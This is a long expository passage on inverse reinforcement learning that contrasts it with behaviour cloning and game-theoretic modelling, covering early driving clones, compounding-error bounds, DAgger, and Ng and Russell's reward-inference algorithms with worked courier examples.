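# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward function from demonstrations, compared with behaviour cloning and game-theoretic modelling

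## Three ways to model an agent known only by its behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. The agent may be a taxi driver, a helicopter pilot, a pedestrian or another machine. The record consists of traces, or demonstrations, which are sequences of the states the agent was in and the actions it took there. A driver's trace, for example, includes positions, turns and braking, but not the driver's purpose.

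*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for wanting to know that purpose. One is to have a machine take over the task. In a well-known early case, researchers learned an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. The other is only to predict what the agent will do, such as which route a taxi will take, where a pedestrian is heading, or how a patrol that someone wants to slip past will move.

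Engineers could also try to specify the purpose by hand, but Abbeel and Ng (2004) explain in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why this is difficult. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb, a mild preference for the middle lane and other factors. Both researchers were competent drivers, but they did not believe they could put exact weights on these factors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with particle accelerators, where operators judge whether a beam is "good" using intuition built over decades of practice.

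Behaviour cloning copies an agent's actions without inferring their purpose. Game-theoretic modelling assumes the purposes of several agents and computes how they would respond to one another. Inferring a reward usually takes more computation than copying and rests on stronger assumptions, so the comparison depends on what knowing the reward adds.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a task. A state s is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For a courier driving across a city, this might include the junction the courier has reached and the time of day. An action a is something the courier can do in that state, such as turning left. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Turning left on a quiet street almost certainly takes the courier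 to the next junction, but roadworks may keep the van where it was. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the courier takes action a in state s.

The last ingredient is the reward function R(s, a), a number for each state and action. (Some authors attach the number to the state alone, which changes little.) The agent is supposed to maximise the long-run sum of these numbers, with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less. The value of a policy is then

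V(π) = the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so a γ close to 1 describes an agent that looks far ahead. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for a policy of high value, whereas inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the rewards from behaviour.

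Most early methods simplify the reward by building it from features, which are measurable aspects of a state or action. Abbeel and Ng suggest, for driving, whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. If φ(s, a) is the list of features and w a list of weights, the reward is the weighted sum R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). The weights stay the same from step to step, so they come out of the long sum:

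V(π) = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = the expected value of φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + …

The quantity μ(π) is called the feature expectations. For the courier, it might be the average discounted minutes driven and tolls paid under a given policy. Two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value under any weights, even unknown ones.

In everyday speech, "intention" covers plans, beliefs and reasons, but in inverse reinforcement learning it means only a reward function. *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning* (2016) uses the word in roughly this way, placing reward inference among "intentional" models and behaviour cloning among "sub-intentional" ones, which predict behaviour through a learned policy alone. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that a reward function by itself is a poor description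 of how aggressive or flexible a clinician is. They also stress that behaviour alone reveals nothing useful until the modeller assumes something about how the agent plans. For example, a courier who picks the best road by one standard takes the same road as a courier who picks the worst by the opposite standard. Inverse reinforcement learning starts by assuming that the courier chooses well.

### Copying actions, inferring rewards, assuming payoffs

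Behaviour cloning treats each recorded state in the traces as a question and the expert's action as the correct answer. A supervised learning algorithm, the same kind that learns to label photographs, adjusts a policy until it assigns high probability to the recorded actions, for instance by minimising the sum of −log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists as advantages that the method needs neither the dynamics nor a reward and takes little computation. The method produces only a policy, so *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how these methods model travellers, warns against using it for welfare analysis, which estimates how much better or worse off a change such as a new toll would leave people. Small copying errors can also accumulate as they lead the policy into states that the expert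 never visited.

Inverse reinforcement learning takes the traces and a Markov decision process whose reward is missing, and looks for a reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal or nearly so. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". A typical algorithm guesses a reward, computes a good policy for it, compares that policy with the expert's traces, corrects the guess and repeats. Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, which *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) identifies as a major drawback of most such algorithms. The classical versions also need the transition probabilities, or at least a simulator or real environment for trying out actions, but Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025),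 in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, list four methods published between 2022 and 2024 that train on fixed data. Many rewards fit the same traces, so every method also needs a rule for choosing among them.

Game-theoretic modelling works in the opposite direction, from payoffs to behaviour. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, sum up most of game theory in a question: "*knowing* what the agents want, how will they act?" The modeller lists the players, their possible actions, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions, then computes an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing theirs alone. Suppose two couriers each count a euro as 3 minutes. A free road takes 22 minutes however many vans use it. A road with a 1-euro toll takes 15 minutes for one van and 24 if both use it. Counting the toll,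 the second road is equivalent to 18 minutes for a lone van and 27 minutes each for two. In equilibrium, one courier takes the toll road and the other takes the free road, since neither would do better by switching. This prediction uses no recorded behaviour, so it depends entirely on the assumed payoffs, which can be doubtful in real applications. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, notes that game models of lane changing often take their payoffs from physics-based formulas instead of learning them from data.

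| Approach | What it assumes | What it learns | What it outputs | Data or simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert's actions are worth copying, and new states resemble recorded ones | A mapping from states to actions | A policy | Recorded state–action pairs; no simulator |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The expert acts optimally, or nearly so, for some reward of a chosen form | A reward function | A reward and, by planning with it, a policy | Traces, plus the dynamics or a simulator in the classical versions |
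| Game-theoretic modelling | Each agent's payoffs are known, and the agents play an equilibrium | Nothing in the pure form; in practice sometimes a few calibrated parameters | A joint prediction, with a strategy for each agent | Players, actions and payoffs; traces only for calibration or checking |

The usual argument for inferring a reward is that it carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never visited. A learned reward may instead capture the expert's preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, which the robot can use to choose roads anywhere. Arora and Doshi write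 that even a small change in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless while the reward stays valid.

So far this is only an argument. Abbeel and Ng are describing a presupposition of reinforcement learning, not reporting a measurement, when they call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* adds that a reward transfers only if it has captured a stable preference, and not something peculiar to one city, such as its congestion or the errors of its sensors.

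Researchers use "game-theoretic" in three ways. The plainest use is for models of several agents whose payoffs depend on one another. In Song's game, one driver can cut in or stay in lane, and a driver behind can yield or keep going. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) poses the inverse problem for this setting as finding payoff weights that make the recorded joint actions consistent with an equilibrium.

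Researchers also use the term "game-theoretic" for imitation learning that sets two parts of a learning program against each other. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a method from 2016, a discriminator learns to distinguish the learner's traces from the expert's, while the policy learns to produce traces that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. The expert's demonstrations need not involve any other agent.

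Finally, the demonstrator and the learner can be the players in a game. In the standard example, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person knows the reward function and a robot does not. Both try to achieve a high reward, so the person has a reason to act in ways that reveal the reward function to the robot. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) discusses this approach alongside inverse game theory. The unqualified phrase "game-theoretic modelling" refers to predicting the behaviour of several agents from assumed payoffs.

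### What a courier's choices reveal

A courier has twice chosen between a free road and a toll road. The first time, the courier took a free 20-minute road over a 12-minute road with a 5-euro toll. The second time, the courier took a 15-minute road with a 1-euro toll over a free 22-minute road. Assume that the courier minimises

minutes + v × euros

for some fixed v, the number of minutes of driving that the courier would accept to save one euro. The reward is minus this cost, the features are minutes and euros, and v is the only unknown.

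If the first choice was optimal, then 20 ≤ 12 + 5v, so v is at least 1.6. If the second was optimal, then 15 + v ≤ 22, so v is at most 7. These bounds mean that the courier values time at between about 8.60 euros an hour (v = 7) and 37.50 euros an hour (v = 1.6). That is a wide range, but it is enough for some predictions. If the courier is offered a free 30-minute road and an 18-minute road with a 1-euro toll, the toll road is better whenever 18 + v < 30, which means v < 12. Every value between 1.6 and 7 satisfies that, so the model predicts that the courier will take the toll road.

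The courier might next choose between a free 25-minute road and a 20-minute road with a 2-euro toll. The toll road is better if 20 + 2v < 25, which means v < 2.5. The interval contains values on both sides of 2.5, so the model makes no prediction. Observing the choice would therefore narrow the interval, to 1.6–2.5 if the courier takes the toll road or to 2.5–7 otherwise.

| Free road | Toll road | Minutes saved per euro | Choice |
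|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 12 minutes, 5 euros | 1.6 | Free road (observed) |
| 22 minutes | 15 minutes, 1 euro | 7 | Toll road (observed) |
| 30 minutes | 18 minutes, 1 euro | 12 | Toll road (predicted) |
| 25 minutes | 20 minutes, 2 euros | 2.5 | Undetermined |

The inference can fail if its assumptions are wrong. If the courier's employer refunds tolls of up to 1 euro, the second choice cost the courier nothing, and the upper limit of 7 has no basis. Predictions may then be accurate while the courier keeps the job but fail with the next employer, which is the kind of unstable "preference" that *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns about. Mistakes cause a different problem. If the courier carelessly pays 5 euros to save 6 minutes, strict optimality requires both v ≤ 1.2 and v ≥ 1.6, which no value satisfies, so a usable method has to allow for mistakes.

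Behaviour cloning would do badly on the same data if the record contained only the names of the roads, because a learned preference between two named roads offers no guidance about two new ones. But the cloning algorithm can instead take minutes and tolls as inputs and fit the rule "take the toll road if it saves more than c minutes per euro". The courier refused the toll road at 1.6 minutes per euro and accepted it at 7, so c lies between those values. Under the fitted rule, the courier takes the toll road at 12, but the choice at 2.5 is undetermined. The inferred reward gives the same predictions, because c and v are the same quantity.

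Both results depend on restricting the policy or reward to a simple form. A cloning algorithm with a different policy class (the set of policies it may choose from) could fit the two choices equally well with "refuse any toll above 3 euros", and would then send the courier down the 2-euro road. A reward with a large penalty for tolls above 3 euros also fits both choices. Economists have long estimated preferences from choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares their methods for sequences of decisions with those of machine learning.

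So reward inference has no advantage over a sensibly designed cloning method in the one-step case. Any advantage has to be shown in tasks of many steps, where the best action depends on more than the immediate options. At a junction twenty turns from the destination, the best turn depends on the minutes and tolls of the whole remaining route, not just the next street. A cloned policy has to learn this lookahead from examples, junction by junction. With an inferred reward, a planning algorithm does the lookahead using the single number v. If a bridge closes, v stays the same and the planner can compute a new route without a new demonstration. However, the planner needs an accurate map of the city, unlike the cloned policy.

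## 1989 to 2011: copying the expert's actions

To clone a courier, a researcher splits the traces into state–action pairs, ignores their order and chooses a loss, which measures how far the policy's answers are from the recorded ones. For turns at junctions, the loss can be −log π(a | s), as before. For a steering angle, the squared difference between the predicted and recorded angles serves the same purpose. If the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights θ, training repeats one step many times:

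θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the average loss over a batch of pairs)

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size, so each step brings the policy slightly closer to the recorded actions.

This procedure assumes that the pairs are drawn independently from one source and that future states will come from the same source. That is reasonable for labelling photographs, where a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph, but not for choosing a courier's turns, where a wrong turn determines which street comes next.

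### Early clones: a van and a flight simulator

In *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), Pomerleau (1989) used supervised learning to train a network to steer the Navlab, a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network's main inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser image from a laser range finder. These fed 29 hidden units and then 45 output units, each representing a different curve from sharp left to sharp right. The van followed the curve whose unit was most active.

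The first version of ALVINN learned from simulated road images rather than from a human driver, because collecting real images in enough different conditions was difficult. Pomerleau wrote a program that generated 1,200 of these images. The correct answer for each was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road a few metres ahead. After 40 passes through the images, the network came within two units of the correct answer on about 90% of new simulated ones. It also drove the real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second in sunny weather. Another group at the university had used hand-designed image processing to drive the same course about as accurately at twice the speed. However, such systems had taken months to tune, while ALVINN trained in half an hour.

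Pomerleau next wanted to train the network on a person's driving. He foresaw that a good driver would stay near the centre of the road, so the recording would contain almost no examples of how to return from the edge. The network would need those examples as soon as it made a mistake.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau solved this by generating the missing examples. Software shifted each camera image sideways in 25-centimetre steps, seven to the left and seven to the right, to show what the camera would have seen from those positions, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to correct for each shift. The original image and its 14 shifted copies then replaced 15 older images in a training set of 200. Ten of the discarded images were those on which the network already did best, which kept it from losing what it had learned about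 curves during a long straight stretch.

The network trained for about five minutes while a person drove at roughly 4 miles per hour. It could then steer at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Separately trained networks steered the van on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time. *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC*, a page in the VisionBib computer vision bibliography, lists later runs at 55 miles per hour on highways in light traffic.

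The shifted images added knowledge that was not in the traces. Pomerleau knew how a road looks from a metre to the left and which steering correction would bring the van back. No comparable formula exists for correcting a courier who has turned into an unfamiliar street.

*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 project by Sammut and others in which three people each flew the same route 30 times in a flight simulator. A program used about 90,000 recorded events to build decision trees, which are nested if-then rules, for the controls in each stage of the flight. The resulting autopilot could take off, follow the route and land. It flew very smoothly because simplifying the trees removed many of the pilots' inconsistent corrections. However, such clones could fail completely in situations outside the training data. Bain and Sammut attributed this partly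 to the clones having no representation of goals, and explored methods that learn goals separately from the actions that achieve them.

### How one slip becomes many

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper limit on the damage that small copying errors can do in a task of T steps, where T is called the horizon. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The imitation gap is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's or, if cost is treated as negative reward, the learner's expected total cost minus the expert's.

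Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Researchers can estimate ε by testing the policy on traces not used in training. To see how ε limits the imitation gap, imagine an expert courier who always takes the same action in the same state, and a clone who starts from the same place and meets the same traffic.

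1. Until the clone's first wrong turn, both couriers are in the same place and do the same thing, so their costs are equal.
2. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the clone's error rates in the states that the expert reaches at step 1, step 2 and so on. The first wrong turn comes at step t only if the clone is still with the expert and then errs, which has a probability of at most εₜ.
3. The probability that the clone has gone wrong by step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + εₜ. Since the error rates average ε over the T steps, this sum is never more than Tε.
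4. After the first wrong turn, ε gives no information about the clone, because it covers only states that the expert visits. In the worst case, every later step costs the clone 1 and the expert 0.
5. The expected extra cost at any one step is therefore at most Tε. Adding this up over T steps gives

imitation gap ≤ T × Tε = εT²

For example, suppose that the clone errs with probability 0.01 at each step along the expert's path, that the task has 100 steps, and that a clone that leaves the path never returns. The probability of being off the path at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, so the clone spends about 37 of the 100 steps off the path on average. It errs at some point in 63% of runs, and those runs average 59 steps off the path. If something corrected each error immediately, the expected number of wrong steps would be 100 × 0.01 = 1.

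| Error rate ε | Steps T | Expected steps off the path, no recovery | Expected wrong steps, each corrected at once | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |

In the first row the bound is useless, since a task of 100 steps can't have more than 100 wrong steps. The other two rows show the effect of squaring the task's length. Doubling the length almost quadruples the time off the path, but only doubles the number of wrong steps if each is corrected at once.

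Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends thinking of T as an effective horizon that reflects how long one mistake can propagate, which can be shorter than the full task. If a van can get back to the centre of its lane within two seconds, its effective horizon is short even on a long road. Pomerleau's shifted images can be seen as a way of shortening this horizon.

Some tasks do produce a quadratic penalty. *Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Vodrahalli (2017), describes a game with two buttons, 0 and 1. In the first round, the correct button is the one shown in a picture. In each later round, the correct button is 1 if the new picture differs from the previous correct answer and 0 if they match. An expert never makes a mistake, so the previous button pressed is always the previous correct answer. A clone can learn this rule well, but after one mistake it compares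 each new picture with a wrong answer, and it stays wrong until a second mistake cancels the first.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a 2006 formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in a task of this kind. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, it gives about 29. For small ε, the number grows with the square of T. By 2011, researchers in this line of work regarded this quadratic growth as a consequence of learning only from the expert's own traces, a view that researchers revised in 2024.

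The error rate also counts disagreements that may do no harm. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire consider an optimal expert who chooses at random between two equally good actions. A clone that always picks one of them disagrees with the expert half the time but earns just as much reward. They proved two guarantees for experts who may vary their actions. If the reward per step is between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 2√ε × T² for any expert and at most 4εT³ for an optimal expert.

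The second guarantee improves faster as the error rate ε falls, which led Syed and Schapire to conclude that good experts are easier to imitate and need fewer demonstrations. But both guarantees are very loose. For a 100-step task, neither rules out the worst possible outcome until ε falls below 1 in 40,000.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

One remedy is to train the policy on the states it will reach. Ross and Bagnell's forward training algorithm does this one step at a time. It trains a policy for the first step, runs it, collects the expert's actions for the second step, trains another policy on them, and so on. Each later policy therefore learns from states produced by the policies before it. But this requires a separate policy for every step, which is impractical for a long drive.

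Ross and colleagues replaced this with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which trains a single policy for the whole task:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and clone a first policy from the recording.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and retrain the policy on the whole collection.
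5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation runs.

In step 3, the expert's answers go into the data set but do not control the vehicle. If a cloned courier turns into a dead end, the next training set includes the expert's instructions for getting out. Optionally, the expert also takes control part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data set with irrelevant states.

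The guarantee for DAgger depends on how costly one mistake is if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let u be the largest such extra cost. Now let ε be the policy's error rate on the states that it reaches itself. Compare a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes with one in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The two differ only when the learner errs at step t, so the expected difference in cost is at most uε. Moving the handover from the end of the task to the beginning takes T such changes, and therefore

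imitation gap ≤ uTε

With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 3, the gap is at most 3. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as when a vehicle drives off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound on the gap is again quadratic in T.

DAgger also has to produce a policy with a low error rate on its own states. The proof uses a result from online learning, the study of learners that face a new problem in every round. Each round's policy is scored by its average loss on the states it reaches. Retraining on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best in the previous rounds. For certain well-behaved losses, the average score under this strategy approaches εN, the average loss over N rounds of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of the policies must do as well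 as the average, so its loss on its own states is close to εN. If the number of rounds is roughly proportional to uT, that policy's imitation gap is at most uTεN plus a constant.

The guarantee is only useful if εN is small. If a policy class contains a good imitation of normal driving but nothing that also handles the states reached after mistakes, more rounds will not help. The proof also doesn't cover many neural networks, because their losses don't have the required mathematical form, although Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well with learners outside the theory.

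### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human expert supplied the steering. The policy was a linear function of a small version of the screen image, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds of DAgger the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that mixes policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

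Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries from mistakes. Bagnell puts its failure rate at about three or four per lap. He rules out memorisation as the cause, because the clone's errors on held-out images were close to its training errors. He also rules out the limits of a linear policy, because DAgger succeeded with one.

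The second test was Super Mario Bros., in which a character runs through stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long on average. This time the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner received only features of the screen image. DAgger's policy travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average. The cloned policy's distance stopped improving early, partly because Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to one. DAgger's policy got stuck in the same places in early rounds and learned from the expert's answers how to get out.

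The gain was much smaller in the third test, which was reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A classifier that treated each letter separately got 82% of characters right. Cloning, which gave the classifier the correct previous letter during training, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger reached 85.5%. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the input for the next prediction, so errors have less chance to build up than in a game.

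Bagnell also describes using DAgger to fly a small aircraft between trees in a dense forest, where it did nearly as well as a human pilot. Most of the remaining crashes happened when the aircraft dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. The policy reacted only to the current camera image, so it needed some form of memory as well as better examples.

### The cost of an available expert

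DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in the states the learner reaches. Over twenty rounds, the kart experiment required about 20,000 steering labels from a person, and the Mario experiment required about 100,000 labels, which was practical because the expert was a program. With historical traces, such as a taxi company's old records, the expert may no longer be available. The learner also has to act while it is still poorly trained, which is harmless in a racing game but dangerous on a public road.

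This helps because the learner trains on the states it will meet in use. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) still describes this as the main difference between interactive methods and those that learn only from recorded data. The mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's is called covariate shift.

DAgger corrects which states the policy is trained on, but still scores the policy by whether it agrees with the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, note that such methods don't use information about how bad the consequences of different actions are. A small difference in steering in the middle of the track may therefore count as much as an equal one at the edge. Bagnell suggests replacing the expert's preferred action with an estimate of how hard it would be for the expert to recover from each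 mistake. This requires an expert who can say how bad different outcomes are, which Abbeel and Ng doubted they could do even for their own driving.

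## 1998 to 2000: posing the inverse problem

People's behaviour may contain evidence of the costs they weigh, even when they can't state those costs. Control engineers were already studying this idea in the 1960s. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law, such as a fixed rule for setting a ship's rudder according to its heading, and looked for every cost function that would make it optimal. He solved the problem for linear systems with one control and quadratic costs. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) then showed that if the cost can include products of the state and the control, every linear rule without memory is optimal for some quadratic cost, so assuming optimality may rule out very little.

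In economics, Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, inferred a cost function from the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it for about $8,000. Rust had ten years of mileage and replacement records for 104 buses, but no record of how much Zurcher thought a breakdown cost in lost goodwill. He guessed the parameters of the cost function, computed the best replacement rule for them, calculated how probable Zurcher's actual decisions were under the model, and adjusted the guess to raise that probability. Rust described this as solving the "inverse" problem, and many later algorithms use a similar loop.

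Rust also concluded that Zurcher looked ahead instead of minimising each month's cost separately. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found two types of error in Rust's analysis and pointed out that the original test had a p-value of 0.053, just short of the usual 5% standard. Ten years of Zurcher's decisions were therefore weak evidence of how far ahead he planned.

### Russell's question

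Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning and named it inverse reinforcement learning. The task is to find the reward function that an agent is maximising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment, including its body.

Part of the motivation came from biology. Researchers were using reinforcement learning to model how bees forage and how songbirds learn to sing, but they had to choose the reward themselves. Ng and Russell later pointed out that a bee might weigh nectar against flight distance, time, and the risk from wind and predators. Nobody can work out those weights in advance, so researchers have to estimate them from what bees do. A plausible guess about the reward can also be wrong. Biologists had proposed that horses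 change gait to save energy, but a later experiment suggested that they break into a gallop when the forces on their legs become too large.

Russell observed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in later work on how much of a reward can be recovered.

### When a reward explains a policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began by describing all the reward functions that fit a given policy. They assumed a finite number of states, known dynamics, a reward that depends only on the state, and a complete policy, which specifies an action even for states that the agent rarely reaches. To simplify the notation, they called the agent's chosen action a1 in every state, which loses no generality because actions can be labelled differently in each state.

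The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R is a column of numbers, one reward for each state. P_a1 is a table whose row i gives the probability of reaching each state after taking a1 in state i, and P_a is the same table for action a. γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column it multiplies unchanged. The inequality must hold in every row for each action other than a1, so a task with n states and k actions produces n(k − 1) inequalities.

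The condition follows in three steps:

1. Let V be the column of values, where each entry is the long-run discounted reward from one state if the agent always takes a1. This equals the reward in that state plus γ times the average value of the next state, so V = R + γP_a1 V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R.
2. Suppose the agent takes action a once and then goes back to a1. It gets the same reward in its present state either way, because R does not depend on the action. The deviation therefore fails to pay if a1 leads to states that are at least as valuable on average, which means (P_a1 − P_a)V ≥ 0.
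3. If no single deviation pays, a longer series doesn't pay either. The last deviation in a series is a single one followed by a1, so replacing it with a1 cannot lower the value. The same argument then applies to the one before it, and so on. Discounting makes deviations in the very distant future negligible.

For a small example, suppose that a courier can wait in district A or district B, and can choose either one for the next period. The courier always chooses B, going there from A and then staying. The value of being in B is R(B)/(1 − γ), and the value of being in A is R(A) + γR(B)/(1 − γ). The difference between them is R(B) − R(A), so the condition reduces to

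R(B) ≥ R(A)

Every reward that satisfies this fits the courier's behaviour perfectly. The choice among these rewards matters when the courier has a new option, such as waiting in a district C with a reward of 0.

| R(A) | R(B) | Interpretation | Prediction if C becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The courier has no preference | Any district is equally good |
| 0 | 1 | B is attractive | The courier stays in B |
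| −1 | 0 | A is unpleasant | B and C are equally good |
| −2 | −1 | Both are unpleasant, A more so | The courier moves to C |

The first row shows the zero-reward problem. If every state has a reward of 0, every policy is optimal, so this reward fits any behaviour and predicts nothing. Any other constant reward has the same problem.

Some behaviour fits only these useless rewards. If the courier shuttled between A and B when it could have stayed at either, leaving A would imply that B is at least as valuable, and leaving B would imply the reverse. The two values, and therefore the two rewards, would have to be equal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, note that Ng and Russell's method is likely to return a reward of zero when an agent pursues a series of conflicting goals. They instead divide the record into stretches and infer a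 reward for each. For the courier, this would produce one reward for trips to B and another for trips to A.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell added two preferences to the optimality condition. The first was for rewards that clearly separate the agent's action, a1, from the alternatives. In each state, the margin is the average value of the next state after a1 minus the same quantity for the next-best action. They maximised the sum of these margins over all states. A zero reward gives a margin of zero in every state, so it scores lower than any reward that makes a1 strictly better somewhere. But doubling a reward also doubles its margins, so they had to cap the size of the reward in each state at Rmax.

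They also preferred simple rewards, and therefore subtracted a penalty proportional to the sum of the rewards' absolute values. This kind of penalty tends to set the reward in most states to exactly zero. The full problem is to maximise

(sum of the margins over all states) − λ × (sum of |R(s)| over all states)

subject to the optimality condition and to −Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. After a standard rewriting, this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that ordinary software can solve efficiently.

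In the two-district example with Rmax = 1, the program maximises

2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)

If λ is below 2, the solution is R(A) = −1 and R(B) = 1. The courier appears to dislike A exactly as much as they like B, although nothing in the record supports this. If the researcher rules out negative rewards, the solution is 0 for A and 1 for B. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the solution is zero everywhere.

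Zhu and colleagues derived a general formula for this threshold. They suggest setting λ just below it to get the simplest reward that still gives information about the agent's preferences. They find a suitable value by binary search.

A researcher with more data can rely less on such preferences. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) uses traces from a policy known to be worse than the expert's and looks for a reward that maximizes the gap between the two. In its experiments, a few of these traces were enough to avoid useless rewards.

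### Three algorithms and their tests

Ng and Russell's first algorithm is the linear program above, with a separate reward for each state. They tested it on a 5-by-5 grid in which an agent travels from one corner to the opposite corner and is rewarded only at the destination. The agent chooses among four directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction. Given the optimal policy and the dynamics, the algorithm recovered a reward close to the true one. The recovered reward became simpler as λ increased, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* illustrates.

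The second algorithm handles tasks with too many states for a table, or infinitely many. It builds the reward as a weighted sum of features and checks the optimality condition only at a sample of states. There may be no useful weighted sum of the chosen features that satisfies the condition everywhere, so the algorithm permits violations but counts them double. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) extended the exact condition to continuous states by replacing the tables with infinite matrices.

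Ng and Russell tested this version on the mountain car problem, in which a simulated car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up speed because its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill. The true reward was −1 for every step until the car reached the top. The algorithm searched for a reward that depended only on the car's position, and the one it found closely matched this pattern.

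The third algorithm needs only traces, together with a simulator. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations from the traces.
2. Choose a random policy as the first candidate and estimate its feature expectations by running it in the simulator.
3. Use a linear program to find feature weights that make the expert's value exceed the candidates' values by as much as possible.
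4. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the candidates.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

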